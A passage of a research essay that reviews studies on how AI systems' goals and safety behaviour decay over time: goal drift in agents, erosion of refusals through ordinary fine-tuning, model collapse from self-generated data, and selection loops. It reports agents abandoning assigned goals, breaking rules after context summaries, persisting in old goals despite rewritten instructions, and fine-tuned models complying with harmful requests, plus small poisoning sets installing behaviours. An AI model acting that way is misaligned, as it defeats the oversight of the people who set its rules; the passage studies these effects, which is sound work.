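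Arike and colleagues suspected the agents were imitating their own earlier actions. When they replaced the temporary phase with meaningless text of the same length, most agents drifted much less. When they kept the messages to the agent but replaced its replies with nonsense, drift increased with the number of nonsense replies. They considered this evidence only suggestive.

Repeated runs of most of these agents moved away from the goal in the same direction, which counts as decay. The exception was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose goal persisted in the harder test. But the emails and news stories mostly determined the direction, so the experiment is more like adding a new source of selection than removing an old one.

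Drift was also fairly easy to detect. When the researchers asked the agents at the end what their goal was, the answers closely matched their behaviour. An institution could use such questions to check its systems, but the answers would not reveal a change that a system had reason to hide.

### Newer models and inherited drift

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the stock-trading experiment with models from 2025, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. Apart from minor fluctuations, all the newer models kept to the profit goal under pressure, at least over the task's 30 steps.

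The researchers then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted for 30 steps. The newer models could read its record, and their instructions still specified the original goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift and generally made it worse. Versions of Gemini and Claude that reason before answering usually identified the right goal but did not pursue it consistently. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to it. In a longer test with a temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 returned to the original goal within ten steps. Many of the others put new money into the right stocks but kept the wrong ones they had inherited.

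The models that continued the drift inherited the decay through a written record. The effect depends on the task. In a simulated emergency room, agents had to put insured patients first while messages and deaths pushed them to favour the sickest. Most models recovered after taking over from GPT-4o-mini, and only Qwen3-235B still showed notable drift.

Finnveden and colleagues' archived minds could have the same weakness. Even a perfectly preserved judge might start to continue the pattern of its successors' work after reading decades of it. This is another reason to tell archived minds only what they need to know.

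Persisting in a goal can also be a fault, because an institution that wanted to correct its founders' mistakes would need AI systems that accept legitimate changes. When Menon and colleagues rewrote an agent's standing instructions halfway through a task, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal.

### Drift towards values a model already holds

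*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that write software. Each agent completed 12 programming tasks under an instruction that favoured one value over another, such as convenience over security. In some runs, comments in the code argued for the opposite value. The researchers ran each condition ten times on three models.

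GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly drifted towards security and privacy. When the instruction was to keep users' personal details in the data, GPT-5 mini always obeyed without hostile comments but almost always disobeyed with them. When the instruction favoured speed over security checks, its violation rate rose from zero at the start to 100% by the ninth task. Both models rarely drifted in the opposite direction, but Grok Code Fast 1 sometimes abandoned privacy for more useful data in response to comments.

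GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 obeyed the instruction less over time but probably kept the values they learned in training. The direction of drift therefore depended on what each model already valued. If the same holds after competition ends, an AI system whose operators neglect their instructions might fall back on its trained values, which would be reassuring only if those values were good.

The apparent amount of drift in the experiment also depended on how it was measured. In some runs without hostile comments, an automatic check of the code found violations, but a model that looked for deliberate ones found none. Saebo and colleagues think these agents may have lacked the skill to follow the instruction.

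### Values that exist only in the text

Some agents get their values entirely from text that describes a character. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) created about 1,200 such characters from answers to the World Values Survey, an international opinion poll. Three models played these characters in about 4,000 conversations on subjects such as the retirement age. After each conversation, the software added a summary to the character's memory so that changes could build up.

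Only 2% to 7% of the characters drifted. Most kept the values they first expressed, but more than half of all characters failed to express their assigned values from the start. A researcher who compared only the assigned values with the final ones would have mistaken this early failure for drift.

Text can also disappear when an agent's working record becomes too long, because software often replaces the older parts with a short summary. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave agents built on seven models a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, and later asked them to break it. The agents never broke the rule while the full record was available, but they did in 30% of cases after one summary. Other models judged whether the rule had survived in 81 of the summaries. Agents broke it in none of the 18 cases where it had survived and in 40% of the 63 where it had not.

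This is decay through inaccurate copying. Shorter summaries preserved fewer rules, with 88% surviving when the limit was 300 words but only 23% when it was 15. Violations of rules specific to one organisation rose by 50 percentage points. Violations of general safety norms, such as not destroying a company's live database, rose by only 6 points, because models often refuse requests to break them even without a rule. In a separate test on three of the models, Chen put organisation-specific rules in a message that the software never summarised, and violations did not rise.

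## Safety training worn down by training for other tasks

The effects of fine-tuning stay in a model's weights and pass to every later copy, unlike the effects of drift within a single task. Developers often fine-tune a finished model for a job such as maths or programming. The training data usually contain no harmful requests, so nothing in them rewards the model for refusing one. In this respect, refusals are like the unused abilities of Lenski's bacteria.

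Clymer and colleagues ran a small test of such training on Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o-mini, but the results were inconclusive. Larger experiments on refusals have found substantial losses, though not in every model.

### How much refusals weaken

Researchers have known about this effect since 2023, when Qi, Zeng and colleagues published *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. The team trained two models on Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers, and then gave them 330 harmful requests. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5 for harm. The share with the worst score rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Meta's Llama 2 7B. Training on Dolly, a similar collection, also weakened both models' refusals.

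*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on newer models. It compared full fine-tuning, which trains all of a model's weights, with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of extra ones. The table shows the share of harmful requests that drew unsafe answers.

| Model | Weights trained | Before | After 100 Alpaca examples | After 5,000 |
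|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | All | 6% | 75% | 71% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | LoRA | 6% | 2% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | All | 7% | 64% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | LoRA | 7% | 5% | 9% |

Training all the weights also damaged Llama's general abilities. Its score on MMLU, a four-choice test of knowledge, fell from 69% to 55% after 100 examples and to 28% after 5,000, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The LoRA results are therefore better evidence that refusals are unusually fragile, because after 5,000 examples with LoRA, Llama had lost only about three points on MMLU but gave unsafe answers to 45% of harmful requests.

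Training all the weights on 5,000 examples weakened refusals no more than training them on 100 did. The decline seems to have levelled off, as it does in Lynch's model. In a second test, training on 100 harmless examples lowered one model's share of safe answers from 90% to 47%, close to the 45% it had before extra safety training.

Newer models don't seem to be more robust. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained three models on many sets of 1,000 examples from Alpaca and Dolly. Averaged across the sets, the share of unsafe answers after training was about 7% for Llama 2 7B (2023), 33% for Llama 3.1 8B (2024) and 19% for Qwen3 8B (2025). These averages don't account for differences between the models before this training.

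Other results differ between models in ways that the models' ages do not explain. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, trained two small models on 100 school maths problems. Qwen3 1.7B's average harm score rose from 1.2 to about 3.5 on a five-point scale, while Llama 3.2 3B's stayed between 1.1 and 1.4. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports substantial losses of safety in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B after training on problems from the same collection. None of these experiments included the strongest models of 2026.

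### Imitation and trial and error

In the experiments above, the models learned to imitate example answers. Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which a model generates its own answers and a program rewards the correct ones. In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods on maths and programming. Imitation raised the share of harmful answers by 25 percentage points on average, while reinforcement learning lowered it by three points.

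Their explanation treats training as a change in how often a model uses each of its possible ways of answering. If training multiplies the frequency of each way by a weight w, before rescaling the total to 100%, then

change in average safety = Cov(safety, w) / average w.

Cov is the covariance, which is positive if training favours the safer ways of answering and negative if it favours the less safe ones. Biologists use the same formula, part of the Price equation, to calculate a correlated response, meaning a change in one trait caused by selection on another. Suppose a model uses two ways of answering equally often, one safe 90% of the time and the other 50%. If both solve maths problems equally well, training on maths leaves average safety at 70%. If the less safe one solves more problems and training makes the model use it three times as often as the other, average safety falls to 60%.

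Cho and colleagues argue that a reward for correct maths should have little connection with safety. Their training also penalises a model for moving away from a fixed copy of its earlier self, although they gave this penalty very little weight. Qwen2.5 32B, the model that started out safest, gave more harmful answers after reinforcement learning, which can't be seen from the paper's average. Its share of harmful answers on the largest test rose from 10% to 16%. Two versions that other developers had trained by imitation reached 28% and 50%.

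Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, found much larger losses. They tested models that developers had trained to reason about maths, science or code. The original models gave unsafe answers to fewer than 5% of 313 harmful requests. The reasoning models, some of them trained only by reinforcement learning, gave unsafe answers to 60% to 95%. Yong and Bach counted even mildly harmful answers as unsafe, which may explain part of the difference from Cho and colleagues' results. Reinforcement learning can therefore preserve refusals better than imitation does, but it doesn't reliably protect them.

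### Why random change cannot explain the loss

A model with n parameters can change in n independent directions. Suppose refusals depend on only d of those directions, and training for another task moves the weights in a random direction. Springer and colleagues prove that, on average, a fraction d/n of the move's squared length lies in those d directions.

If n is a billion and d is a thousand, the share is one in a million. For small moves, the damage grows with the square of the distance moved in the sensitive directions. If those directions all matter equally, a random move would therefore do about a millionth of the damage of an equally long move made entirely within them. If harmless training made random moves, it should hardly affect refusals. It often affects them more than that, so its moves cannot be random with respect to the sensitive directions.

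A small but consistent push would be enough to cause the damage. In the example, a typical random step has 0.1% of its length in the sensitive directions, and the steps partly cancel. After 10,000 steps, the total movement in those directions is about a tenth of one step's length. If each step instead moved the weights by the same 0.1% in one constant sensitive direction, the total would be ten steps' length, which is 100 times as far and would cause 10,000 times the damage. Mutation accumulation experiments separate bias from random spread in the same way.

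Wang and colleagues measured a push of this kind. They trained a copy of a model on harmful answers and recorded the direction in which its weights moved. When they trained the original on harmless data, its weights moved steadily in the same direction. This happened in all six combinations of three models and two datasets. One plausible reason is that almost all examples in instruction data show the model doing what the user asks, so training on them strengthens compliance in general.

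### The curvature account

Springer and colleagues argue for a different mechanism, in which the path of training bends towards the sensitive directions. This could cause damage even if the task did not push the model in those directions at first.

A simplified example shows how. Suppose x and y are two adjustable quantities in a model, both starting at zero, and y also controls refusals. Training tries to make the following quantity as small as possible, where c is a small positive number:

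−x − cxy.

At the start, changing y alone makes no difference to the task, so training increases only x. Once x has grown, increasing y helps too, and the path bends. After training for a short time t, x is about t and y is about ct²/2. If the damage to refusals is λy²/2, where λ measures how sensitive they are to y, the damage is about

λc²t⁴/8.

Doubling the training moves y four times as far and does 16 times the damage. If the task had pushed on y directly from the start, y would have grown in proportion to t, and doubling the training would have done only four times the damage. Damage that grows as the fourth power of t would explain why refusals can seem stable for a while and then fail quickly.

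The account depends on three assumptions, which are unevenly supported. The first is that refusals depend on a few directions in the model's weights along which small changes do great damage. Springer and colleagues estimated the sensitivity of the weights from 100 safe answers and found that a few directions dominated. But an estimate from 100 answers can identify at most 100 sensitive directions, so some concentration was inevitable.

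Guo and colleagues made a more informative comparison, between 100 refusals and 100 science questions. On average, the most sensitive direction in each part of the network accounted for 49% of the measured sensitivity for refusals and 27% for science questions. This supports the claim that few directions matter. But extra safety training had made refusals roughly 100 times less sensitive in most layers, which fits poorly with the idea that safety training leaves a model that small changes can badly damage.

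The second assumption is that training on the task barely changes the weights along the sensitive directions at first. Springer and colleagues measured the overlap between the total weight change and those directions after training, so their results cannot show whether the overlap started small. When they trained all the weights, the more harmful datasets mostly produced more overlap. With LoRA, the relationship was unclear. Training that moved the weights along the sensitive directions from the start would also produce overlap by the end.

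The third assumption is that the task bends the path towards the sensitive directions, as the term cxy does in the example. Springer and colleagues did not measure this, because it required too much computation, and they did not test whether displacement grows as t² or damage as t⁴. Their proof also subtracts an error term that grows as t³ and then ignores it, although t³ is larger than t⁴ early in training (100 times as large at t = 0.01). The proof therefore does not establish the fourth-power law for real models, although the law holds in the simplified example.

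Wang and colleagues' measurements fit only part of the curvature account. In Qwen3 8B, safety declined slowly at first and then collapsed, as might be expected under a fourth-power law. But the weights moved fastest towards the harmful direction early on and then slowed, while under the curvature account they should start slowly and speed up. The comparison is imperfect because this direction is not the same as Springer and colleagues' sensitive directions. There is good evidence that the random-direction model fails, but curvature is only one possible reason.

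### What survives inside the model

A model that stops refusing may still recognise harm. When Yong and Bach asked the reasoning models to classify the harmful requests, the models labelled 95% to 99% of them unsafe. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) likewise distinguishes a model's recognition of harm from its tendency to act on that recognition.

Guo and colleagues traced this difference through the layers of a model as it began to answer. After training on harmless data, the internal signal for refusing still grew from layer to layer, but the signal for complying grew earlier and ended up stronger. When they made each answer begin with an apology such as "I'm sorry", unsafe answers fell from 60% to 2% in one version of Llama and from 86% to 35% in another. A fixed apology contains no information about which requests are harmful, so these models had probably kept much of what they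 needed to refuse.

The researchers also copied the final layer's internal state from the model before harmless training into the model after it. This restored 97% of the original preference for refusing, and they concluded that the final layer was the main cause of the change. That conclusion is doubtful because the final layer's state almost completely determines the next word. Copying it would restore the preference even if the change had begun much earlier in the network.

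Like the island weavers, these models can still recognise a threat. If a model labels a request harmful but helps with it anyway, it may have lost a value, or it may only ever have had a habit of refusing.

Refusal is only a proxy for values. A model could refuse because it has learned to apologise when it sees certain words, without any wider disposition to avoid harm. It could also become less willing to refuse while remaining honest in its other work. Experiments on refusal show that it can weaken quickly, but they don't show whether honesty or concern for users would weaken at the same rate.

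### Safety examples as maintenance

*Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats the loss of refusals as a case of catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses an earlier skill while learning a new one. A common remedy is to mix examples of the old skill into the new training. In evolutionary terms, this restores some selection for refusals.

Adding safety examples to the new training had modest results at first. When Qi and colleagues mixed 250 safety examples into GPT-3.5 Turbo's training on Alpaca, the share of answers with the worst score fell from 32% to 22%, still well above the original 5.5%. Using 1,000 examples worked about as well. Yong and Bach later had much more success with safety examples that included written reasoning. Adding 50 of these to a model's reasoning training produced refusal rates above 95%, and the model remained good at reasoning.

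Repair can also be quick. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, ten safety examples reduced unsafe answers to zero after training on 100 harmless examples, and 50 safety examples were enough after training on 5,000. Scores on general knowledge tests mostly changed little, but those tests don't measure whether the repaired models had also begun to refuse harmless requests.

Yong and Bach's result suggests that a model can keep both its refusals and its ability to reason, so the loss of refusals looks more like a side effect than a true trade-off. The loss is fast and occurs in several families of models, which is the pattern Cooper and Lenski expected from trade-offs in bacteria. But if refusing harmful requests made a model worse at maths, restoring refusals should have reduced its ability to reason. Refusals seem to need only occasional practice, whereas a cavefish would need a lot of energy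 to maintain its eyes.

*Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes that too many safety examples can make models refuse harmless requests. Its experiments trained Mistral and Llama models on programming, German summaries and science questions in all six possible orders. Without safety examples, the models ended up less safe than they began, and how much less depended largely on which task came last. Restoring a model's safety once, early in a series of training rounds, would therefore not guarantee that it is safe at the end.

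Maintenance also depends on having suitable data. *GR-SAP* (Fang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) notes that developers usually do not release a model's original safety training data, even when they release its weights. The researchers had language models generate substitutes, which greatly reduced the loss of safety. An institution could avoid needing substitutes by archiving the original data with the model.

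Another approach is to reduce the damage that each round of training does. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes a method that leaves out the training examples that would change the weights most. Llama 3.1 8B trained this way gave unsafe answers less than a fifth as often as it did after ordinary training. This filtering is more like lowering a mutation rate than restoring selection, because it prevents some damage but doesn't reward the model for refusing.

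### If competition ends but training continues

An institution without rivals might still keep training its models to be better scientists, engineers and administrators. Each round could change the models' values as a correlated response, even if nobody wanted that change and no competitor rewarded it. These changes could happen much faster than random drift because successive rounds might push in the same direction. Running many separate lines of models would not help if the institution trained them all on similar data, since they would tend to change in the same way.

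Less frequent training would slow the erosion of safety training, but the end of competition would speed it up if developers had included safety examples mainly because of users and rivals. Maintenance seems inexpensive, at least for refusals, so neglect may be a greater danger than expense. But each round of maintenance would also reinforce whatever the institution had decided its models should refuse.

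## Models trained on their own output

In most of the experiments on refusals, the training data came from outside the model, but developers increasingly train models on text that earlier models wrote. Giorgio Gilestro, a biologist at Imperial College London, notes in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* that AI-generated examples make up more than 98% of the data for alignment training in documented cases. Developers who want human text may still collect AI-generated text from the web. Liu and Han (2026), in *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It*, cite a survey of 900,000 English web pages first found in April 2025, in which a detector flagged 74% as containing some AI-generated text. An institution without rivals could go further and let each model write and select the training data for its successor.

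### Model collapse

*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) defines model collapse as the decline in generative models' performance as developers train each new generation on more AI-generated data. *Context Collapse* (2026) credits Shumailov and colleagues with drawing attention to the problem in 2024. They found that rare events in the original data vanished, the models' behaviour narrowed, and the damage was irreversible. Later theoretical work suggested that a model could stop getting better at handling new cases even if only 0.1% of its training data was AI-generated.

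Models kept improving after 2024, even though developers trained them on large amounts of AI-generated text. *Context Collapse* mentions an assessment that many catastrophic scenarios depend on unrealistic training set-ups. In the first collapse study, models degraded only slightly when researchers kept 10% of the original data. Other researchers avoided collapse by adding each generation's output to the existing data instead of replacing that data. The 2024 results are therefore a poor forecast for the AI industry, but they show what can happen to a closed line of models.

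### Why sampling from a parent is genetic drift

The Wright-Fisher process is geneticists' standard model of drift. Each generation has a fixed number of gene copies, n, each copied from one drawn at random from the previous generation. Gilestro shows that a simple learner follows exactly the same process. Gilestro treats a model's knowledge as a list of items, such as facts, capabilities or ways of behaving, each with a frequency in the model's output. The child model trains on n samples of its parent's output and then produces each item as often as it appeared in those samples.

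*Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) proves the same result for a model that picks words purely by how common they are. If a word has frequency p and the next generation learns from n samples, the word's expected frequency stays at p, with a variance of p(1 − p)/n. The word can still disappear by chance, because the samples miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. By the same formula, 200 samples have less than one chance in a billion of missing a behaviour found in 10% of the parent's answers. The chance is 13% for a behaviour found in 1% of answers and 82% for one found in 0.1%.

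When many separate lines of models descend from one ancestor and each trains on its own output, their behaviour drifts at random, and each line keeps losing variety. If 1% of the ancestor's answers showed some behaviour, then after enough generations about one line in a hundred would show it in every answer and the rest would never show it.

Gilestro measures variety by H, the probability that two randomly chosen outputs differ. When two outputs of the child trace back to the same one of its n training samples, which happens with probability 1/n, they are identical. Otherwise they trace back to two separate draws from the parent and differ as often as the parent's own outputs did. So each generation multiplies H by (1 − 1/n), and after t generations its expected value is

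H₀(1 − 1/n)ᵗ.

With n = 200, diversity halves in about 138 generations.

Here n is the number of training samples, not the number of models, so an institution with a single line of models could still keep drift slow by generating a lot of data. With a million samples, diversity would take about 693,000 generations to halve, and random sampling would not threaten anything a model does often. But a response that appears in one output in a million would still be missing from the training data 37% of the time. Random sampling therefore threatens dispositions that a model rarely has occasion to show, such as how it responds to an attempted coup.

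### Losses that do not reverse

In an asexual population, each lineage carries all the harmful mutations of its ancestors. If the individuals with the fewest mutations happen to die out, the others cannot combine their undamaged genes to recreate them. The minimum number of mutations in the population then rises by one and rarely falls again. Biologists call this Muller's ratchet, after the geneticist who warned about relaxed selection in humans.

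A line of models that learns only from its own output has a similar problem, because later generations cannot copy a behaviour that is missing from the sample. In Gilestro's simulation, a line that adopted its own collapsed output as its new standard never recovered what it had lost. The simulation reproduces only the ratchet's irreversibility, not the steady supply of harmful mutations that drives it in organisms.

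An archived ancestor still has the lost items, but mixing it back in can lower accuracy. In one of Gilestro's experiments, three lines of a small language model learned six skills over six generations. Lines that never mixed ended with 80% accuracy. Lines that averaged their weights with those of their own ancestor from three generations earlier ended with 66%, and lines that averaged with a contemporary ended with 27%.

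### Why the number of real examples matters

Adding real data to each generation works like immigration into a small population. Suppose the child trains on n samples from its parent and m samples from a source that never changes, such as an archive of human text. Diversity no longer falls to zero but settles at a level that Gilestro calculates. When m is much smaller than n, this level is close to a fraction

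2m / (2m + 1)

of the source's diversity. The size of the rest of the training set has dropped out.

Tracing two outputs back through the generations shows why. In each generation, there is a chance of about 1/n that they are copies of the same training sample, in which case they are identical. There is also a chance of about 2m/n that one of them comes from a real sample, in which case they differ as often as two draws from the source. A larger training set makes both events rarer in the same proportion, so it doesn't affect which is likely to come first. The real sample comes first 2m times out of 2m + 1.

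One real sample per generation therefore preserves about two thirds of the source's diversity, and ten preserve about 95%, whether the model trains on two hundred samples or two million. Conservation biologists similarly use the rule of thumb that one migrant per generation is enough to keep a small population connected to a larger one. Gilestro adds that there is no safe threshold, because diversity rises smoothly with the number of real samples per generation.

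High overall diversity does not protect every rare item. An item with frequency p in the source appears among m real samples with probability 1 − e^(−mp). If m = 1/p, the item has only a 63% chance of appearing in each generation, and a 95% chance takes three times as many samples. A response found in one of every ten thousand real examples would need at least ten thousand real examples every generation. More may be needed, since a single copy can easily disappear in the next round of sampling.

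A limited amount of real data preserves more if developers know what they want to protect. Gilestro divided 1,000 items into ten topics. When all the real data concerned one topic, about half of that topic's rare items survived, compared with 7% when the same amount of data covered all ten. For AI values, this favours archiving examples of conduct in rare but serious situations rather than more ordinary conversation. A small, targeted set of bad examples can also affect a model. Gilestro cites work in which about 250 documents were enough to install a rare behaviour in models of very different sizes, although the largest had seen twenty times as much other data as the smallest.

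### When copying is biased

Trained networks do not copy their samples exactly. Gilestro found that two networks that generate sequences gave some probability to items they had never seen, which slowed the collapse but also let spurious items persist. A network that generates images favoured items that were already common, which sped up the collapse. Adding one adjustable bias to the Wright-Fisher process reproduced both effects.

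The image network learned to draw the ten handwritten digits in three stroke thicknesses, making thirty kinds of image. Gilestro then trained a fresh copy on the first network's drawings, another on that copy's drawings, and so on. After fifteen generations without real data, the thirty kinds had become one blurred shape. When real digits made up about 10% of each generation's data, all thirty kinds survived.

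Diffusion models, another kind of image generator, also have a bias that sampling cannot explain. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) identifies four sources of error in repeated retraining and shows that one of them, an approximation in how the models work, is enough to push them steadily away from the real data.

Liu and Han found a strong shared bias in language models. They took eight open models from six organisations and had each write continuations of short passages of human text. They pooled the results, trained every model on the whole pool starting from its original weights, and repeated the process for five generations. The models' style changed greatly, though they did not start repeating themselves. Common function words such as "the" and "of" fell from 211 to 78 per thousand words. All eight models moved in nearly the same direction, and a second run with different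 random samples almost exactly matched the direction of the first. Under random drift, the two runs should have moved in different directions.

The change was also slowing down. When Liu and Han continued one run for five more generations, the models changed less than a fifth as much as they had in the first five. In Lynch's model, the decay of a trait slows in the same way.

Human text slowed the change but didn't stop it. After five generations, models whose pool was one quarter human text were about 0.7 generations behind comparable models with no human text, and models whose pool was half human text were about 1.7 generations behind. One quarter of the pool was 525 texts, which by the rule for real samples should have prevented almost all the loss of diversity from random sampling.

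The rule fails here because it applies only to random loss. Suppose each round of training makes some behaviour b more common than it was in the training data, and real data make up a share g of that data. The model's distance from the source, x, becomes (1 − g)x + b in the next generation, so it settles at

x = b/g.

If b is one percentage point, the behaviour ends up two points too common when half the data are real, and 20 points too common when 5% are. The effect of a bias therefore depends on the share of real data, not the number of real examples. Gilestro's results are consistent with this. In one of the sequence networks, output kept getting closer to the truth as the share of real data rose, whereas in the exact copying model a few per cent of real data gave nearly all the benefit.

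Liu and Han also tested what happens when one model dominates. When Microsoft's Phi-2 wrote 90% of the pool, the ecosystem changed more slowly, lagging about two and a half generations behind one where all models contributed equally, but the other models' writing did not end up closer to Phi-2's. When a different model wrote half the pool, the change slowed less or not at all. A dominant supplier would therefore not necessarily pass its character on to the models that learn from it.

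### From capabilities to values

None of these experiments measured values. Gilestro's items are capabilities or kinds of output, and Liu and Han measured style. It is an inference that values would behave the same way. The inference is most plausible for a value that shows up in how often a model gives some kind of answer, such as admitting that it doesn't know, and weaker for a general disposition. A model that has never seen an example of refusing to help rig an election may still refuse, because it refuses similar requests. That refusal could then survive many generations without appearing in any training sample.

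Researchers have tested values more directly in models that learn from a selection of their own answers. To predict the result, they borrowed a formula from animal breeding. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give this breeder's equation as

R = h²S.

The selection differential, S, is the gap between the average of the chosen parents and the average of the whole population. The heritability, h², is the share of that gap that the offspring inherit, and R is the resulting change in the population's average. If the hens in a flock average 250 eggs a year, the farmer breeds from hens that average 270, and their daughters average 256, then S is 20, R is 6 and h² is 0.3.

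### Breeding a value

Experiments on "value dynamics" in 2026 applied this reasoning to two small language models, Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B. The experimenter first trained them either to seek risk or to write insecure code. In each round, the model wrote six answers to every prompt. A judge, usually another model, compared each answer with an alternative and kept the two it preferred, and the model trained on those. The experimenter then used separate prompts to measure the value again before the next round. Risk-seeking was measured by the share of answers that chose a gamble. To measure insecure coding, the experimenter had the model describe its own coding habits and scored how insecure the descriptions were from 0 to 1.

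Two measurements predicted the selection differential. Spread is the standard deviation of the value among the six answers, and agreement is the correlation between the value and the judge's preferences. The prediction is simply

S ≈ spread × agreement.

If a model chooses the gamble in 30% of its answers, the spread is about 0.46. If the judge's agreement is 0.5, about 53% of the answers it keeps should choose the gamble. The formula needs almost no correction for how strictly the judge selects, because the best two of six draws from a normal distribution average about 0.95 standard deviations above the mean. Keeping only the best answer would cause a larger change.

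The model's value then moved close to the average of the answers the judge had kept, as if heritability were nearly 1. Forecasting the next round's value as that average gave a mean error of 0.081 over 340 rounds, compared with 0.128 for a forecast of no change. Forecasts of a run's final value from first-round measurements alone had a mean error of 0.118, compared with 0.431 for no change. Most of the movement came in the early rounds.

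The forecasts are impressive, though some of the figures are less impressive than they look. Across 367 rounds, spread times agreement accounted for 80% of the variation in the selection differential, but much of that is arithmetic, since both sides of the formula are calculated from the same answers and the same judge's preferences. A forecast of no change is also easy to beat when a judge consistently favors one direction. The more informative result is that conditions stayed stable enough for the first round to predict the last.

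A judge that chose at random would have an agreement of zero, so the formula predicts no steady change. Any consistent change under such a judge would have to come from the training itself, like the shared change of style in Liu and Han's models. Comparing results under a real judge with results under a random one therefore separates selection from mutational bias.

The results of two interventions fit the theory. In one run, the answers had become so alike that the judge could no longer select among them. Adding answers from the original, untrained model restored the variation, and the value began to change again. In another run, the model had become almost entirely risk-seeking, and replacing the judge with one that always picked the safest answer reversed the trend. Each was a single experiment. The project took five weeks and covered only two kinds of value in short runs, so it doesn't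 establish that the same formula would predict changes in honesty or concern for others in a much larger model.

### Selection without rivals

A system that chooses its own training data still selects among values after outside competition has ended. Even a slight preference can shift those values more than drift does. Suppose half of a model's answers show some value, the judge's agreement with that value is 0.1, and the model trains on 200 answers per round. If the answers stay as varied as their mix allows, the share showing the value rises from 50% to about 93% in ten rounds. Random sampling alone would typically move that share by about 11 percentage points in either direction over the same ten rounds.

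Selection can favor a value even when the judge isn't looking for it. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) trained a small model on multiple-choice arithmetic with four options, rewarding only correct answers. Each question came with a hint from a supposed user. When hints were right at least half the time in training, the model learned to follow almost every hint, including wrong ones. When they were right 25% of the time or less, or when there were no hints, it ended up with almost no tendency to follow them. At 25%, a hint is no better than a random guess, so following it brings no extra reward.

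Soubki and colleagues tracked the change with the Price equation, which Cho and colleagues used to explain why training on maths can weaken refusals. They describe it as a way to account for past changes, not to forecast future ones. Their experiment still shows how deference to users could spread under a judge that scores only accuracy. *Online Data Selection Is Implicit Alignment* (2026) extends the point to software that picks training examples for efficiency. Its choices also affect how often the model refuses requests, tells the truth or flatters users.

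Selection can make matters worse if a system judges its answers by whether they agree with one another. *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025) describes a loop in which a model that rewards its own most common answers loses variety in its solutions, which makes the reward less informative. In a simulation by Gilestro, 60 agents scored only on agreement settled on a confident but wrong consensus. That result follows almost directly from the scoring rule, but an institution whose models all approved of one another's work would be using much the same rule.

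Riis reaches a more hopeful conclusion about selection by an independent standard. In simple models that predict each word from the few before it, publishing everything the models wrote gradually removed the deeper patterns in the text. Publishing only text that met a demanding quality standard preserved some of those patterns indefinitely. Selection can therefore preserve a trait as well as erode it, if someone supplies the standard.

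Applying a standard reliably takes a lot of testing. Hu and Tang studied language models that rewrote their own instructions and kept a new version if it scored better on a small test. After the first rewrite, only 4% to 39% of new versions were real improvements. When the system reused the same 16 test questions in every round, the final version's score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than its accuracy on new questions. With 256 questions, the gap was one to five points. Choosing the version with the highest score favors versions that were lucky on the test. These tests measured ability, and the models' weights did not change, but an institution that chose each new model by a short test of its values would have the same problem.

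An archived model could serve as a judge whose preferences never change, but its influence could still vary because agreement also depends on the answers it compares. Changes in agreement caused most of the remaining forecast error in the value dynamics experiments. In one set of runs that differed only in their random seeds, these changes were enough to make the value rise in some runs and fall in others.
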